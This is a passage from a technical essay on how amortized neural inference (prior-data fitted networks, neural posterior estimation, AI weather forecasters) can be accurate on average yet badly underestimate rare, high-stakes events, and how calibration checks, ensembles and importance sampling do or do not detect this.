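| Context | The loss that even the exact answer incurs because the table has a limited number of rows | No |
| Transport | The change in loss because real use favours tasks on which the network does worse, or better, than average | Yes |
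| Off-support | The network's loss on tasks the prior can't produce, compared with the closest task it can | Yes |

The context term can be large when events are rare. In Ebrahim's simulations, samples of 3,000 patients with a 3% event rate included only about 90 events, and the logistic regression met the study's basic calibration criteria in at most half of those samples.

The off-support term can be negative because a network sometimes generalises beyond its prior and predicts better than the closest task in the prior would. Training doesn't ensure this, because it includes no tasks outside the prior's support, so the result depends on the network's design.

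For rare, high-stakes inputs, the most important feature of the formula is that the amortization term is an average over the training prior, regardless of which tasks the network receives in use. Suppose the rare region in the first worked example, with its error of 1.46 nats, is a group of tasks that makes up one in 100,000 of the training tables. If every task in use came from that group, the amortization term would still be about 0.0002 nats, and the other 1.46 nats would count as transport. A developer could therefore correctly measure a tiny amortization error and still deploy a network that fails on most of the tasks it receives. Hülskamp and colleagues leave open how to measure coverage, transport and off-support error.

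### What disagreement between networks can reveal

For the networks people actually use, there is no reference answer. Hülskamp and colleagues therefore turn to something they can measure, which is how much several networks disagree when each has trained independently from a different random start and on different tables. Averaging the predictions of such a group, or *ensemble*, gives a simple identity. For any input,

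average error of the members = error of the averaged prediction + gain from averaging,

where each error is the KL divergence from the exact answer. The gain is zero if the members all agree and positive otherwise. Averaging removes this part of the error, and developers can estimate it on new tables from the prior without knowing the exact answer, by checking how much averaging lowers the log loss. The error of the averaged prediction is the part the members share, and their disagreement provides no information about it.

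Suppose the exact probability of harm is 0.3, and two networks return 0.001 and 0.003. Their average error is 1.30 nats, and averaging the predictions removes only 0.04 nats of it because both networks are badly wrong in the same direction. If they had returned 0.001 and 0.6, their average error would have been 0.82 nats, and averaging would have removed nearly all of it.

Independently trained networks could plausibly agree on wrong estimates for rare inputs. If they share a design, prior and training objective, they all train on few examples from the same regions, and they may all extrapolate from the same common inputs. Each network trains on different tables, but the same program generates all of them.

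More training and larger networks reduce the disagreement between networks only slowly. Hülskamp and colleagues measured how often two networks chose different labels on real tables from the TabArena benchmark. Beyond about 10,000 training tables, more data lowered this rate from 9.1% to 7.6% for a small version of TabICLv2, and from 6.7% to 3.7% for a simpler design. By contrast, the error due to having too few training tables fell 30- to 50-fold over the whole range of training sizes. Increasing the network from 1.5 million to 9 million parameters lowered the disagreement rate from 7.5% to 5.9%. These results suggest that independent training runs settle on different solutions, and that more data doesn't remove the differences. Hülskamp and colleagues suspect that the error the networks share fell much faster with size, but they couldn't check this without a reference.

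Ensembles give a small but dependable improvement. Averaging the predictions of several networks improved the log score by 1.7 to 3.1% at four smaller network sizes, on contexts within the training range. For eight full-size TabICLv2 networks, the average beat the typical member on all 38 classification datasets in TabArena. On another 170 real datasets, the gain was 0.8% after each of three stages of training, although the members improved from stage to stage. Four networks gave about 85% of the gain from eight. Each prediction takes one pass per network. Methods that use less compute by sampling variations of a single trained network mostly gained less, probably because the variations stay close to one solution.

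A small share of inputs accounted for much of the gain, as with the error against the reference. Hülskamp and colleagues think these inputs are plausibly the ones rare under the prior, but they didn't measure rarity here either. They also found that little of the gain came from inputs on which the networks were confident. This is reassuring only if the confident predictions are right. If every network confidently rated a harmful action as safe, there would also be almost no gain, so the identity can't distinguish the two cases.

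Some evidence from other kinds of model shows that shared error can be large. *Wrong Together* (2026) studied an ensemble of AI models that simulate human users and found that 58% of the variance in their errors was common to all of them. Disagreement between the models was still a useful warning, but it was better at detecting errors in the difference between two estimates, where a constant shared bias cancels out, than errors in the estimates themselves. A guardrail compares the estimate itself with a threshold, so disagreement would be a less reliable warning there.

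In *Position*, Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) trained ten networks on a curve that oscillates rapidly on the left and is smooth on the right. The networks all missed the oscillations in a similar way because their training favoured smoother curves, so they disagreed little there even though their predictions were plainly wrong. Unlike the networks of Hülskamp and colleagues, these had all trained on the same data, so their disagreement also left out the effect of drawing a different dataset. But different data would not have removed the bias towards smooth curves. Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating such uncertainty estimates as lower bounds in safety-critical work.

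*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that when networks fit one fixed dataset exactly, their remaining disagreement comes from their random starting weights. The size of that disagreement depends on a training setting, so it can be far too large or far too small as a measure of uncertainty.

Disagreement between networks seems to help detect unfamiliar tables. Hülskamp and colleagues compared 30 datasets within the range of the training prior with 38 that fell outside it or involved a shift over time or between groups. The median divergence between the networks' predictions was about four times as high in the second set (0.0043 nats against 0.0011). The networks chose different labels in only 2.2% of cases in the typical unfamiliar dataset, compared with 1.0% in the first set, and this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.06).

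## Simulation-based inference in the sciences

Scientists often have a simulator, a program that produces data from known causes, and want to infer the causes of real data. An epidemiologist's simulator turns an infection rate and a recovery rate into the course of an epidemic. A physicist's simulator turns the masses of two colliding black holes into the signal a detector would record. These causes are the simulator's *parameters*, and the scientist wants their posterior given one real epidemic or signal.

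Bayes' rule requires the *likelihood*, the probability of the observed data under each setting of the parameters. A short formula gives the likelihood of two failures in ten fuses. But an epidemic simulator makes thousands of random choices, and many different sequences of choices can produce the same output. The likelihood is the sum of the probabilities of all the sequences that produce the observed data, which is usually infeasible to compute. Ordinary MCMC is also infeasible in these cases because each step uses the likelihood.

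*Neural posterior estimation* (NPE) requires only a simulator that can run. A program draws parameters from the prior and runs the simulator with them, and a network learns to predict those parameters from the output. Training is almost the same as for prior-data fitted networks, except that those learn to predict the next outcome. The NPE network returns a probability distribution over the parameters, often a bell curve reshaped by learned transformations.

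NPE has the same weakness as those networks because its training score is an average over whatever the simulator produces under the prior. Without a likelihood, there is usually no reference posterior to compare against, so scientists have had to find other ways to detect a bad one.

### Posteriors that are too narrow

*A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?* (Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues, 2021) tested seven algorithms on seven problems. Two of the algorithms, NPE and neural ratio estimation, were amortized. Neural ratio estimation trains a classifier to tell matching pairs of parameters and data from mismatched ones. The other five algorithms start afresh for each observation. Three are sequential neural methods, which run the simulator in rounds and concentrate each round on the parameters that look plausible so far. The last two are forms of approximate Bayesian computation,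 which keeps the parameters whose simulated output resembles the real data. The problems included a toy example, a queue of customers, particle collisions, gravitational waves and streams of stars disturbed by dark matter.

Hermans and colleagues measured *expected coverage*. For each new simulation, whose true parameters are known, their test finds the smallest region that holds, say, 95% of the algorithm's posterior. Over many simulations, that region should contain the true parameters 95% of the time. If it contains them less often, the posteriors are too narrow, or *overconfident*. The researchers trained the amortized networks on between 1,024 and 131,072 simulations and tested each on at least 5,000 new ones. The other algorithms had to be rerun for each of 300 observations, which took around 2,800 days of processor time per algorithm, compared with 200 for an amortized one.

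Every algorithm was overconfident on at least one problem. Overconfidence was worst with few simulations, especially in the algorithms that start afresh for each observation, but running many simulations didn't always prevent it. The amortized methods tended to be more conservative. This may be because, when an early round of a sequential method wrongly excludes some parameter values, later rounds don't simulate them and so can't correct the error. The same could happen in any scheme that concentrates training around one observation, which is otherwise a natural remedy for rare inputs. These problems had at most three parameters of interest, and Hermans and colleagues expect similar or worse results with more.

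Averaging the estimates of five independently trained networks gave higher coverage than a typical single network, but coverage was sometimes still too low. The average is wider because it includes the differences between the networks' estimates. Training each network on a different resample of the simulations didn't always help, perhaps because each training set then contained fewer distinct examples.

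Hermans and colleagues regard overconfidence as much worse than underconfidence. A posterior that is too narrow can lead scientists to reject a true hypothesis, while one that is too wide only fails to reject a false one. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026) adds that a perfect approximation is unattainable, but avoiding overconfidence is realistic.

Several groups have since tried to build this aim into training. *Mitigating Representation Gaps in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Auxiliary Supervision* (Olischläger, Jedhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes two approaches. One adds a penalty for coverage error to the training loss, and the other adds a "balancing" term that pushes the network towards wider posteriors. Hermans and colleagues suggest a simpler option, which is to relabel the regions after training. If the network's 99% regions contain the truth 95% of the time,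 the scientist reports them as 95% regions. But this applies the same correction to every input, including the few that need a much larger one.

All these methods also share a flaw, because a network that ignored the fuse tests and always returned the prior would have perfect coverage and pass. After two failures in ten, it would put the chance of a bad batch at 10% instead of 89%, and the chance that the next fuse fails at 2.9% instead of 18%. "Conservative" here means wide, and a wide posterior can still badly underestimate a danger indicated by the evidence. Hermans and colleagues therefore recommend also measuring how much the network learns from the data.

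Networks can develop a partial version of this on their own. Most NPE systems have one network that compresses the data into a short summary and another that turns the summary into a posterior. According to Olischläger and colleagues, if part of the summary contains no useful information about some parameter, the second network learns to ignore that part. The first network then gets almost no signal to improve it, and the system keeps returning the prior for that parameter. To fix this, they also train the summary to predict the average value of each parameter, which closed the gap in all but one of their case studies.

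### Simulation-based calibration

The standard check on such a network is *simulation-based calibration*, or SBC, from *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (2018). For an infection rate, it could go like this:

1. Draw an infection rate from the prior, say 0.3.
2. Run the simulator at that rate to get an artificial epidemic.
3. Give the epidemic to the network and draw 99 infection rates from the posterior it returns.
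4. Count how many of the 99 are below 0.3. This count, from 0 to 99, is the *rank*.
5. Repeat many times and plot a histogram of the ranks.

If the posteriors are exact, the true rate behaves like a 100th draw, so each of the 100 ranks is equally likely and the histogram is flat apart from chance variation. If the posteriors are too narrow, the true rate often falls above or below all 99 draws, and the ranks pile up at both ends. *Validating uncertainty propagation approaches for two-stage Bayesian spatial models using simulation-based calibration* (2025) explains that a U shape therefore indicates overconfidence and a hump in the middle indicates underconfidence.

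A network that returns the prior gives a flat histogram too. Modrák (2022), in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, points out that earlier versions of SBC could never detect this. The solution is to also rank quantities that depend on the data, especially the likelihood. Many simulators have no computable likelihood, but an easier check is to plot the network's estimates against the true parameters. If the network ignores the data, the estimates won't follow the true values.

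The more serious problem for rare inputs is that SBC and expected coverage both average over everything the prior produces. Suppose a network's 95% regions are right everywhere except in a part of the data space that accounts for one simulation in 1,000, where they never contain the truth. Overall coverage falls from 95% to 94.9%. With 5,000 test simulations, chance alone moves the figure by about 0.3 percentage points, which would hide the drop. The drop would reach twice the chance variation only if the bad region accounted for about one simulation in 150. Detecting a bad region as rare as one in 100,000 by the same standard would take about two billion simulations. Slightly wide posteriors elsewhere could also cancel the shortfall.

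Good average performance is even weaker evidence of reliability on inputs beyond the training range. In *Amortized Factor Inference Networks for Posterior Inference*, Ko and Domke (2026) trained a network on datasets with up to 256 observations. Its 90% intervals contained the true values 87.5% of the time on data like the training data, and 91% of the time in a test with up to 400 observations. With up to 1,024 observations, coverage fell to 57%.

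### Tests for a single observation

A researcher with one real dataset needs to know whether the network is right about that dataset. *Posterior SBC* (Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) adapts the calibration test to this question by drawing parameters from the posterior for the real data instead of from the prior. The test then simulates a second dataset from each draw and computes a new posterior from the real and simulated data together (*Simulations in Statistical Workflows*, 2025). If inference works near the real data, the ranks of the drawn parameters within their new posteriors should be evenly spread.

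The test focuses on the region around the real data, so it can find local errors that ordinary SBC averages away. But the network has to accept twice as much data, and the test needs new simulations for every observation. It also checks only whether the network's estimates are consistent with one another. The simulated parameters come from the network's own posterior, so if that posterior wrongly gives almost no probability to some hypothesis, the test will hardly ever simulate it, and a network that makes the same omission both times can pass.

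A second test trains a classifier to distinguish the network's posterior draws from true parameters, then applies it at the observation of interest. Li, Vehtari and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Bayesian Workflow*, note that in theory the posterior passes this test only if it is accurate, but that in practice the test depends heavily on the classifier's design, its calibration and the number of simulations used to train it. Few of those simulations fall near a rare observation, so the classifier is short of examples there, as is the network it is checking.

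### A network that ignored its data

A network can score well on averaged metrics without using its input. *Amortized Inference for Sampling Distributions Where the Bootstrap Fails* (Deep, 2026) gives a candid account of building such a network. The bootstrap is a standard way to estimate how much a statistic would vary from sample to sample, by repeatedly resampling the one sample available. It gives wrong answers for some statistics, such as the largest value in a sample, and the project aimed to replace it with a network.

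The first version seemed to beat the bootstrap by a wide margin, and its predicted distributions were as close to the truth as the finite number of simulations allowed. But all the training examples from a given data source had the same target distribution, so the network could get the best score by memorising that target and returning it whatever the data were. A five-minute experiment exposed this fault by replacing the data with Gaussian noise or all zeros, which didn't change the predictions. Every conclusion from that version, including comparisons of network designs, turned out to be a result of this fault.

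In the corrected version, each training example has freshly drawn parameters and its own random target, so a constant answer no longer scores best. Every experiment also checks whether the network's intervals widen and narrow with the true ones. A constant predictor would score zero on this check, and the new networks had correlations of 0.95 to 1.00. Deep recommends the check for all amortized inference. But it only tests for dependence on the data across the whole test set, so a network could pass even if its output doesn't depend on its input in a rare region.

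The corrected networks had close to 95% coverage on four problems where the bootstrap is unreliable. One was estimating the loss that a portfolio exceeds on only 1% of days, from 200 days of data. About 13% of such samples contain no loss that large, so no interval built only from the sorted data can contain the true value more than 87% of the time. The network's coverage was 94.7%, compared with 72% for the bootstrap. The network did better because its prior included assumptions about the shape of the tail, but its coverage could fall if those assumptions were wrong. On samples from real market returns, average coverage was 87%, and for the S&P 500, where a few crash days in 2020 make up the entire tail, it was 78%.

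Another of these networks was trained to estimate the upper limit of a uniform distribution. When the values were distributed differently near the limit, its coverage fell to 10% in one case and 5% in another, compared with 98% and 58% for the bootstrap. Retraining on a wide range of distribution shapes restored coverage to about 95%, but this requires anticipating the problem and including them in the prior.

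### Data the simulator rarely or never produces

In *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks*, Schmitt, Bürkner and colleagues (2024) try to warn users when real data don't look like the simulator's output. They add a term to the training loss that makes the summaries of simulated data follow a standard normal distribution. After training, they measure how far the summaries of the real data are from the simulated ones, and flag the data if the distance is larger than chance would explain.

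In one experiment, Schmitt and colleagues used a model of how people make quick choices, for which MCMC can supply a reference answer. They replaced the reaction times in 10% of the trials with fast guesses, very slow responses or a mixture of the two. MCMC and the network used the same simplified model, so any difference between their estimates was amortization error.

| Data | Distance between network and MCMC posteriors | Distance of summaries from training |
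| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Slow responses | 0.55 | 1.18 |
| Fast and slow | 1.90 | 2.33 |
| Fast guesses | 2.66 | 2.68 |

The warning signal got stronger as the error increased, which makes it useful. Since MCMC could fit the contaminated data, those data were probably extremely rare under the model rather than impossible.

The distance score tracked the error less closely in an experiment with handwritten digits, where the network had to recover style features such as slant from an image. It was trained on the digits 0 to 4 in a narrow range of styles. When the network also received the digit's label, the score was 0.03 for ordinary images, 0.17 for familiar digits in extreme styles, and between 2.0 and 2.6 for the unseen digits 5 to 9. But the typical error on the extreme styles was 0.90, well within the range of 0.69 to 1.22 for the unseen digits. The test still detected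 the extreme styles, but a user who took the score as a measure of danger would have worried far less about them than about a new digit. Rare inputs are more like familiar digits in extreme styles, so the score may understate their danger too.

The test missed other changes. In a toy problem with a two-number summary, it could not detect extra noise, although the noise also had little effect on the posterior. A four-number summary revealed the noise but made the network's estimates more sensitive to it. The test is also weaker when there is only one dataset. For a model of the early COVID-19 pandemic, it detected nearly all data from altered models when it had five time series, but with only one, it missed over a third of the data from a model that left out one stage of infection. The test did not flag Germany's actual case counts, and Schmitt and colleagues concluded that the model was adequate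 for that period. That conclusion seems too strong because it rests on a single real series.

The test isn't designed to catch data that lie well within the simulator's range but in a narrow region where it rarely generates samples. Schmitt and colleagues note that the posterior may be poor there too, even though the data look normal.

The alternative to detecting a gap is to broaden the simulator. *Amortized Data Borrowing with Exchangeability-Aware Neural Posterior Estimation* takes this approach to a medical problem. A small clinical study can gain precision from older patient records, but only if the two groups of patients are comparable. The network trains on simulated pairs of studies, ranging from perfectly comparable ones to pairs with different patients, different outcomes or both. Once trained, it takes about 8 milliseconds per pair, roughly a thousandth of the time MCMC needs.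 In the harder cases where outcomes differed, its bias was up to five times smaller than that of the best standard method. The paper sensibly treats the simulator's coverage as part of the method, but the approximation holds only over the simulator's support, which excludes any mismatch that nobody simulated.

### Correcting the network's answer

When the likelihood is computable, there is a way to check and repair an individual posterior. *Importance sampling* draws samples from the network's posterior and gives each one the weight

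w = prior × likelihood / network's probability.

Parameters get large weights where the network underestimates their probability and small weights where it overestimates it. With enough samples, the weighted average approaches the exact answer. This reweighting changes how much each sample counts but leaves the network's distribution unchanged, unlike the gradient refinement used with variational autoencoders.

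Reweighting suits neural posterior estimation (NPE) because NPE's training loss strongly penalises a network for giving little probability to likely values. An insufficiently trained network therefore tends to produce posteriors that are too wide, which are easier to correct than ones that are too narrow. In Ko and Domke's tests on datasets larger than those in training, reweighting cut the distance from the reference posterior by a factor of about 20 in under half a second. When the number of unknowns exceeded the training range instead, reweighting improved the average estimates but worsened the estimated spread.

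The weights can also be used to check whether the reweighted answer is reliable. The *effective sample size*, (Σw)² / Σw², equals the number of samples if all the weights are equal and falls towards 1 if a single sample dominates. A more refined check, the *Pareto diagnostic*, fits a curve to the largest weights to estimate k, a measure of how heavy their tail is. Li and colleagues accept the reweighted answer if k is at most 0.7. Above that, the number of samples needed for a reliable answer soon becomes impractical.

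Their workflow has three stages. The first compares a summary of each dataset with the training simulations and accepts the network's answer unless the summary is farther from the centre than 95% of them. The second reweights the answers for the remaining datasets and applies the Pareto diagnostic. The third runs MCMC on those that fail, starting from the network's samples. On four problems, the datasets divided as follows:

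| Problem | Datasets | Accepted from the network | Accepted after reweighting | Accepted after MCMC | Unresolved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extreme values | 1,000 | 523 | 357 | 87 | 33 |
| Yes-or-no outcomes | 10,000 | 9,519 | 425 | 56 | 0 |
| Perception in mice | 8,526 | 7,213 | 1,215 | 69 | 29 |
| Human decisions | 15,000 | 13,498 | 827 | 554 | 121 |

The workflow took about 12 hours, compared with an estimated 10 days for running MCMC on every dataset. Most of the time saved comes from the first stage, which is also the least strict. Li and colleagues warn that a summary close to the centre doesn't guarantee a good posterior, and the workflow never computes weights for the datasets it accepts at that stage. They compared up to 100 of these posteriors per problem with long MCMC runs and found most were good, but a sample of that size would probably miss a rare failure. For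 high-stakes uses, they suggest sending every dataset through the second stage, and on to MCMC if necessary.

The Pareto diagnostic catches real errors. *Amortized Bayesian Mixture Models* (2025) used a network to analyse individual participants' choices in a psychology experiment. For some participants, the diagnostic showed that the network's posterior was too inaccurate for reweighting to correct. For one of them, MCMC placed two parameters in the tails of the prior, where training examples would have been scarce.

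### A possibility that no sample contains

The diagnostic is computed only from the samples drawn. Suppose the exact posterior gives probability 0.3 to a harmful possibility, and the network gives it 0.001 but is otherwise accurate. If someone draws 1,000 samples from the network's posterior, the chance that none contains the harmful possibility is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%.

If all 1,000 samples are harmless and have the same weight, the effective sample size is 1,000, the maximum possible, and the Pareto diagnostic detects no problem. The corrected probability of harm is then zero, which is even worse than the network's original estimate of 0.001.

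If exactly one sample contains the harmful possibility, its weight is about 430 times that of each other sample. The corrected probability is then 0.30, which is right, and the effective sample size drops to 11, which is a clear warning. Whether the method reveals the error or appears to confirm the wrong estimate therefore depends on whether a single sample happens to contain that possibility.

The chance of a miss depends on the probability the network gives to the harmful possibility, and not on the true one:

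| Network's probability | Chance that 1,000 samples miss it | Chance that 2,000 samples miss it | Samples for a 99% chance of finding it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.004% | Practically zero | 459 |
| 0.001 | 37% | 14% | About 4,600 |
| 0.0001 | 90% | 82% | About 46,000 |
| 0.000001 | 99.9% | 99.8% | About 4.6 million |

The more the network underestimates a danger, the less likely the check is to find it. Li and colleagues drew 2,000 samples per dataset. Ko and Domke drew up to 500 million, which would be enough to find even the possibility in the last row. This took 2 to 10 seconds on their real datasets, but few likelihoods can be computed quickly enough for that many samples.

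Slower sampling with MCMC doesn't necessarily help. The workflow uses MCMC only when a diagnostic fails, and here every diagnostic passes. Even if someone ran it, the chains would start from the same harmless samples. If few plausible steps lead from there to the harmful possibility, all the chains could stay in the harmless region and give similar results.

A better defence is to deliberately draw some samples from the harmful possibility, or from the prior if the prior gives that possibility a reasonable probability. The weights must then account for the change in sampling. This works well for a danger that someone has already described, but protects much less against one that nobody has thought of.

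### When there is no likelihood

Importance sampling needs the likelihood to compute each weight, so it isn't available for many of the simulators that made NPE attractive. Li and colleagues therefore restrict their workflow to models with a computable likelihood. Without a computable likelihood, researchers are left with the calibration tests, the checks on single observations and the alarm for unfamiliar data, and none of these corrects the estimate.

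In *Semi-Amortized Bayesian Inference with Reusable Local Posteriors*, Stevenson, Bürkner and colleagues (2026) propose a compromise for large models. They split the unknowns into blocks and use networks to draw some of the blocks within an MCMC walk, without the usual test for accepting or rejecting each draw. This avoids computing the likelihood for those blocks but leaves the networks' errors uncorrected during the walk.

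However small the networks' average error over the true posterior, the walk can provably settle on an almost completely wrong distribution. This can happen even when the networks are accurate at common values and wrong only at rare ones, if their errors make the rare values hard for the walk to leave.

A hypothetical walk between two states shows how a small average error can badly distort how often a rare state occurs. The walk moves from the common state to the rare one with probability 0.001 and back with probability 0.999, so it should spend 0.1% of its time in the rare state. Suppose a network estimates the first probability correctly but puts the second at 0.00001. Weighted by how often the rare state should occur, this error adds only 0.011 nats to the average loss. But when the walk is simulated with the network's estimates, each visit to the rare state lasts 100,000 steps on average,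 and the walk spends 99% of its time there.

Stevenson and colleagues report that such errors matter less in practice and shrink with longer training. On a model of the maths scores of 256,416 schoolchildren, with 21,757 unknowns, their method agreed closely with an exact sampler on each unknown separately. A classifier could not distinguish the two sets of samples from the nine model-wide parameters alone (51% accuracy), but it reached 76% accuracy when it saw all the unknowns together.

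## Weather networks and extremes absent from their training data

Forecasters traditionally predict the weather by solving the equations of atmospheric motion, starting from an estimate of the atmosphere's current state. Since 2022, neural networks trained on past weather have become an alternative. Once trained, they run 10,000 to 100,000 times as fast as the leading physics models. Most of these networks learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of the global atmosphere that combines observations with a physics model. A typical network takes in the state of the atmosphere and predicts the state six hours later, and repeating this step gives a forecast for days ahead.

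At each step, these networks replace a stretch of physical simulation with one fast pass, so they amortize computation in a wider sense than the Bayesian one used so far. They don't approximate a posterior, and the physics model isn't an exact reference, since a network trained on reconstructed weather can be more accurate than the physics model's forecasts. The errors here are differences between forecasts and recorded weather, and part of each error is due to chance. But severe storms and heatwaves are rare, damaging events with recorded outcomes, so researchers can check the forecasts.

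The networks do very well on average. Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026) report in *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* that the network GraphCast beat a leading physics model on 90% of 1,380 measures. Such scores average over the whole globe and every day of the test period, so tropical cyclones, which cover only about 0.5% of grid points in global climate simulations, have little effect on them.

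### Retraining without the strongest storms

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested whether a network could learn about the strongest storms from weaker ones. They used FourCastNet, an early weather network that takes relatively little compute to train, and measured a cyclone's strength by the air pressure at its centre, which is lower in stronger storms. From the ERA5 data for 1979 to 2015, they removed every moment when the pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals (hPa). This removed a quarter of the data, including nearly all tropical cyclones in Categories 3 to 5, the three strongest. They then tested the network on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 that fell below 970 hPa, roughly Category 5 in ERA5, which were outside the support of its training data and not merely rare in it.

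For comparison, they trained networks on the full data, on data with a random quarter removed but all the strong storms kept, and on data without the strong storms from one ocean basin. They trained five networks on each version, from different random starting weights, and ran each network from 51 slightly different estimates of the initial weather.

| Removed from training | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
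| --- | --- |
| Nothing | Storms intensify, but somewhat too little |
| A random quarter, sparing strong storms | About the same as with the full data |
| Strong storms everywhere in the tropics | Pressure barely falls below 980 hPa, or the storm weakens |
| Strong storms in the Western Pacific only | Pacific storms intensify, many to well below 970 hPa |
| Strong storms in the North Atlantic only | Atlantic storms intensify, many to well below 970 hPa |

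Hurricane Lee's winds strengthened by 85 miles per hour in 24 hours in 2023. When the network was trained on data that included strong storms, nearly all of the 255 forecasts reached Category 5 pressures, although about a day late. When it was trained without them, every forecast had Lee weakening at first, and the pressure stayed above 980 hPa for all five days. It forecast a moderate Category 3 storm, and nothing in its output indicated a problem. Across the 20 storms, none of the forecasts from the network trained without strong storms reached the lowest observed pressure. A few fell to 970 hPa, but only because the calculation had become unstable.

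These are false negatives, and ordinary tests would not have revealed them. The network trained without strong storms scored about as well as the others on global weather, on Category 1 and 2 cyclones, and on the paths of the Category 5 storms.

Training on strong storms in one basin clearly helped with storms in another. For 3 of the 13 Western Pacific storms, the network trained without strong storms from that basin did about as well as the one trained on the full data. But strong storms outside the tropics didn't help. The reduced training data still contained many of these storms with pressures below 988 hPa, but they draw their energy from a different physical process, and their winds relate to pressure differently. Performance seems to depend on whether the training data include events with similar dynamics, rather than similarly extreme values.

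### What removing the storms controls for

A network may underestimate strong storms in an ordinary test because the storms are hard to predict, the grid is too coarse, or the training score favours smooth forecasts. In the removal experiment, these factors affect the compared networks equally, because the networks have the same design and are tested on the same storms from the same starting conditions. The random removal shows that the smaller quantity of data isn't responsible either, and training five networks on each version of the data guards against an unlucky training run. The extra error must therefore come from what was taken out.

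The experiment also establishes which events are new to the network. In an ordinary test set, a storm that is unprecedented in one place may closely resemble a storm from another place that was in the training data.

Sun and colleagues used the same comparison to examine a physical explanation for the failure. Winds and pressures in a real cyclone approximately satisfy a balance of forces, but FourCastNet's forecasts violated this balance near the storm's centre. The violation was about as bad whether or not the training data included strong storms, so it can't be the main reason.

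However, the way Sun and colleagues removed the data may have exaggerated the effect. Training used short sequences, so they also had to remove the 12 hours before any moment below 988 hPa. The remaining storms just above that threshold were therefore ones that did not cross it in the next 12 hours. A network that learned this pattern perfectly would predict that storms stop strengthening there. A natural record also lacks storms stronger than its strongest, but it includes storms that kept strengthening at the levels just below. The experiment is strong evidence that missing examples cause false negatives, but the size of the error may differ when storms are missing by chance. It also used FourCastNet, an older network that gives one forecast at a time. Sun and colleagues expect newer networks to have the same weakness, but they didn't test them.

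### Record-breaking heat, cold and wind

Training one FourCastNet took four processors about a week, and newer networks need more computation. Most other researchers have therefore tested already trained networks on weather beyond the historical record. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compares GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi with HRES, the high-resolution physics model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The record for each grid cell and calendar month is the most extreme value between 1979 and 2017. In 2020, these records were broken 162,751 times for heat, 32,991 times for cold and 53,345 times for wind, counting each grid cell and time separately.

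Across all days, the networks had lower errors than HRES at nearly all lead times for wind and at most lead times for temperature, except for Pangu-Weather's temperature forecasts. On the record-breaking cases, however, HRES did better at almost every lead time. The difference was largest in forecasts only a few days ahead.

In two-day forecasts, the networks also underestimated record heat, cold and wind, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. HRES's errors grew only mildly with this margin for heat and wind, and hardly changed for cold. Zhang and colleagues think the networks' predictions have a soft cap near the most extreme value in their training data. The three networks tended to err on the same events, perhaps because they shared training data, so their agreement would be a weak safeguard.

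### Is the growing error a failure to extrapolate?

In two replies from October 2026, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (*Beyond the record*) and Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*) dispute this interpretation. The three networks each return a single forecast, which training pushes towards the average of the possible outcomes. Even a forecast that matches this average exactly will be too low on days selected because they turned out extremely hot.

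Suppose temperatures follow a bell curve and a perfect forecaster, who always predicts the average of the possible outcomes, can predict 90% of their variance. On days that turn out 4 standard deviations hotter than normal, the forecasts will average 3.6. On days that turn out 6 standard deviations hotter, they will average 5.4. The shortfall grows in proportion to how extreme the day is, from 0.4 to 0.6, even though the forecasts have no cap and the forecaster extrapolates correctly. The forecasts would also exceed 4 standard deviations only about 40% as often as real temperatures do, so they would include too few records.

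But this doesn't explain why HRES did better. HRES simulates one possible future. If it were a random draw from the same perfect forecast, it would exceed the records as often as the real weather does, but it would also average 3.6 standard deviations on days that turned out 4 standard deviations hot. Its chance variations would be unrelated to the real ones, so its typical error on those days would be larger than the perfect average's.

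The choice of reference weather explains more of the difference. Zhang and colleagues mainly scored the networks against ERA5, but scored HRES against its own estimates of the weather at the start of each forecast. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the comparison on a coarser grid, using the same reference for both. On heat and cold records, the networks had smaller errors than HRES when the reference was ERA5, but larger errors when it was HRES's own estimates. On observed wind records, HRES had smaller errors with either reference. Zhang and colleagues had also scored versions of two networks against HRES's own estimates, and HRES did better, but that reference favours HRES. Their evidence for a weakness in the networks is therefore stronger for wind than for temperature.

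*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) uses the same statistical method to convert single forecasts from both kinds of model into probabilities. The networks' forecasts then contain more information about record-breaking weather overall than those of the physics-based models. This comparison measures what a forecast could achieve after an ideal correction rather than its quality as issued.

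### Networks that forecast a range of outcomes

Newer networks produce an *ensemble* of possible futures, so an extreme outcome can appear in some members even when the average is moderate. Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four such networks with the European Centre's physics ensemble for weather over land in 2022. Their main score covers only the part of a forecast beyond the old record and penalises both missed records and false alarms. In two-day forecasts, the networks improved on the physics ensemble's score by 18 to 34% for heat and 34 to 41% for cold. At a threshold two local standard deviations beyond the heat record, the improvement was 55 to 62%. Results for wind were mixed, and one network did worse than the physics ensemble throughout.

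Much of the improvement for heat came from giving lower probabilities to records that didn't happen. For heat beyond the deeper threshold, the network WeatherNext 2 scored 61% better overall but 18% worse in the cases where such heat occurred. There were only 28 of these, some probably from the same heatwave. Reducing false alarms is valuable, but a harm estimator could improve its score in the same way by giving lower probabilities of harm to safe actions, without getting better at recognising harmful ones.

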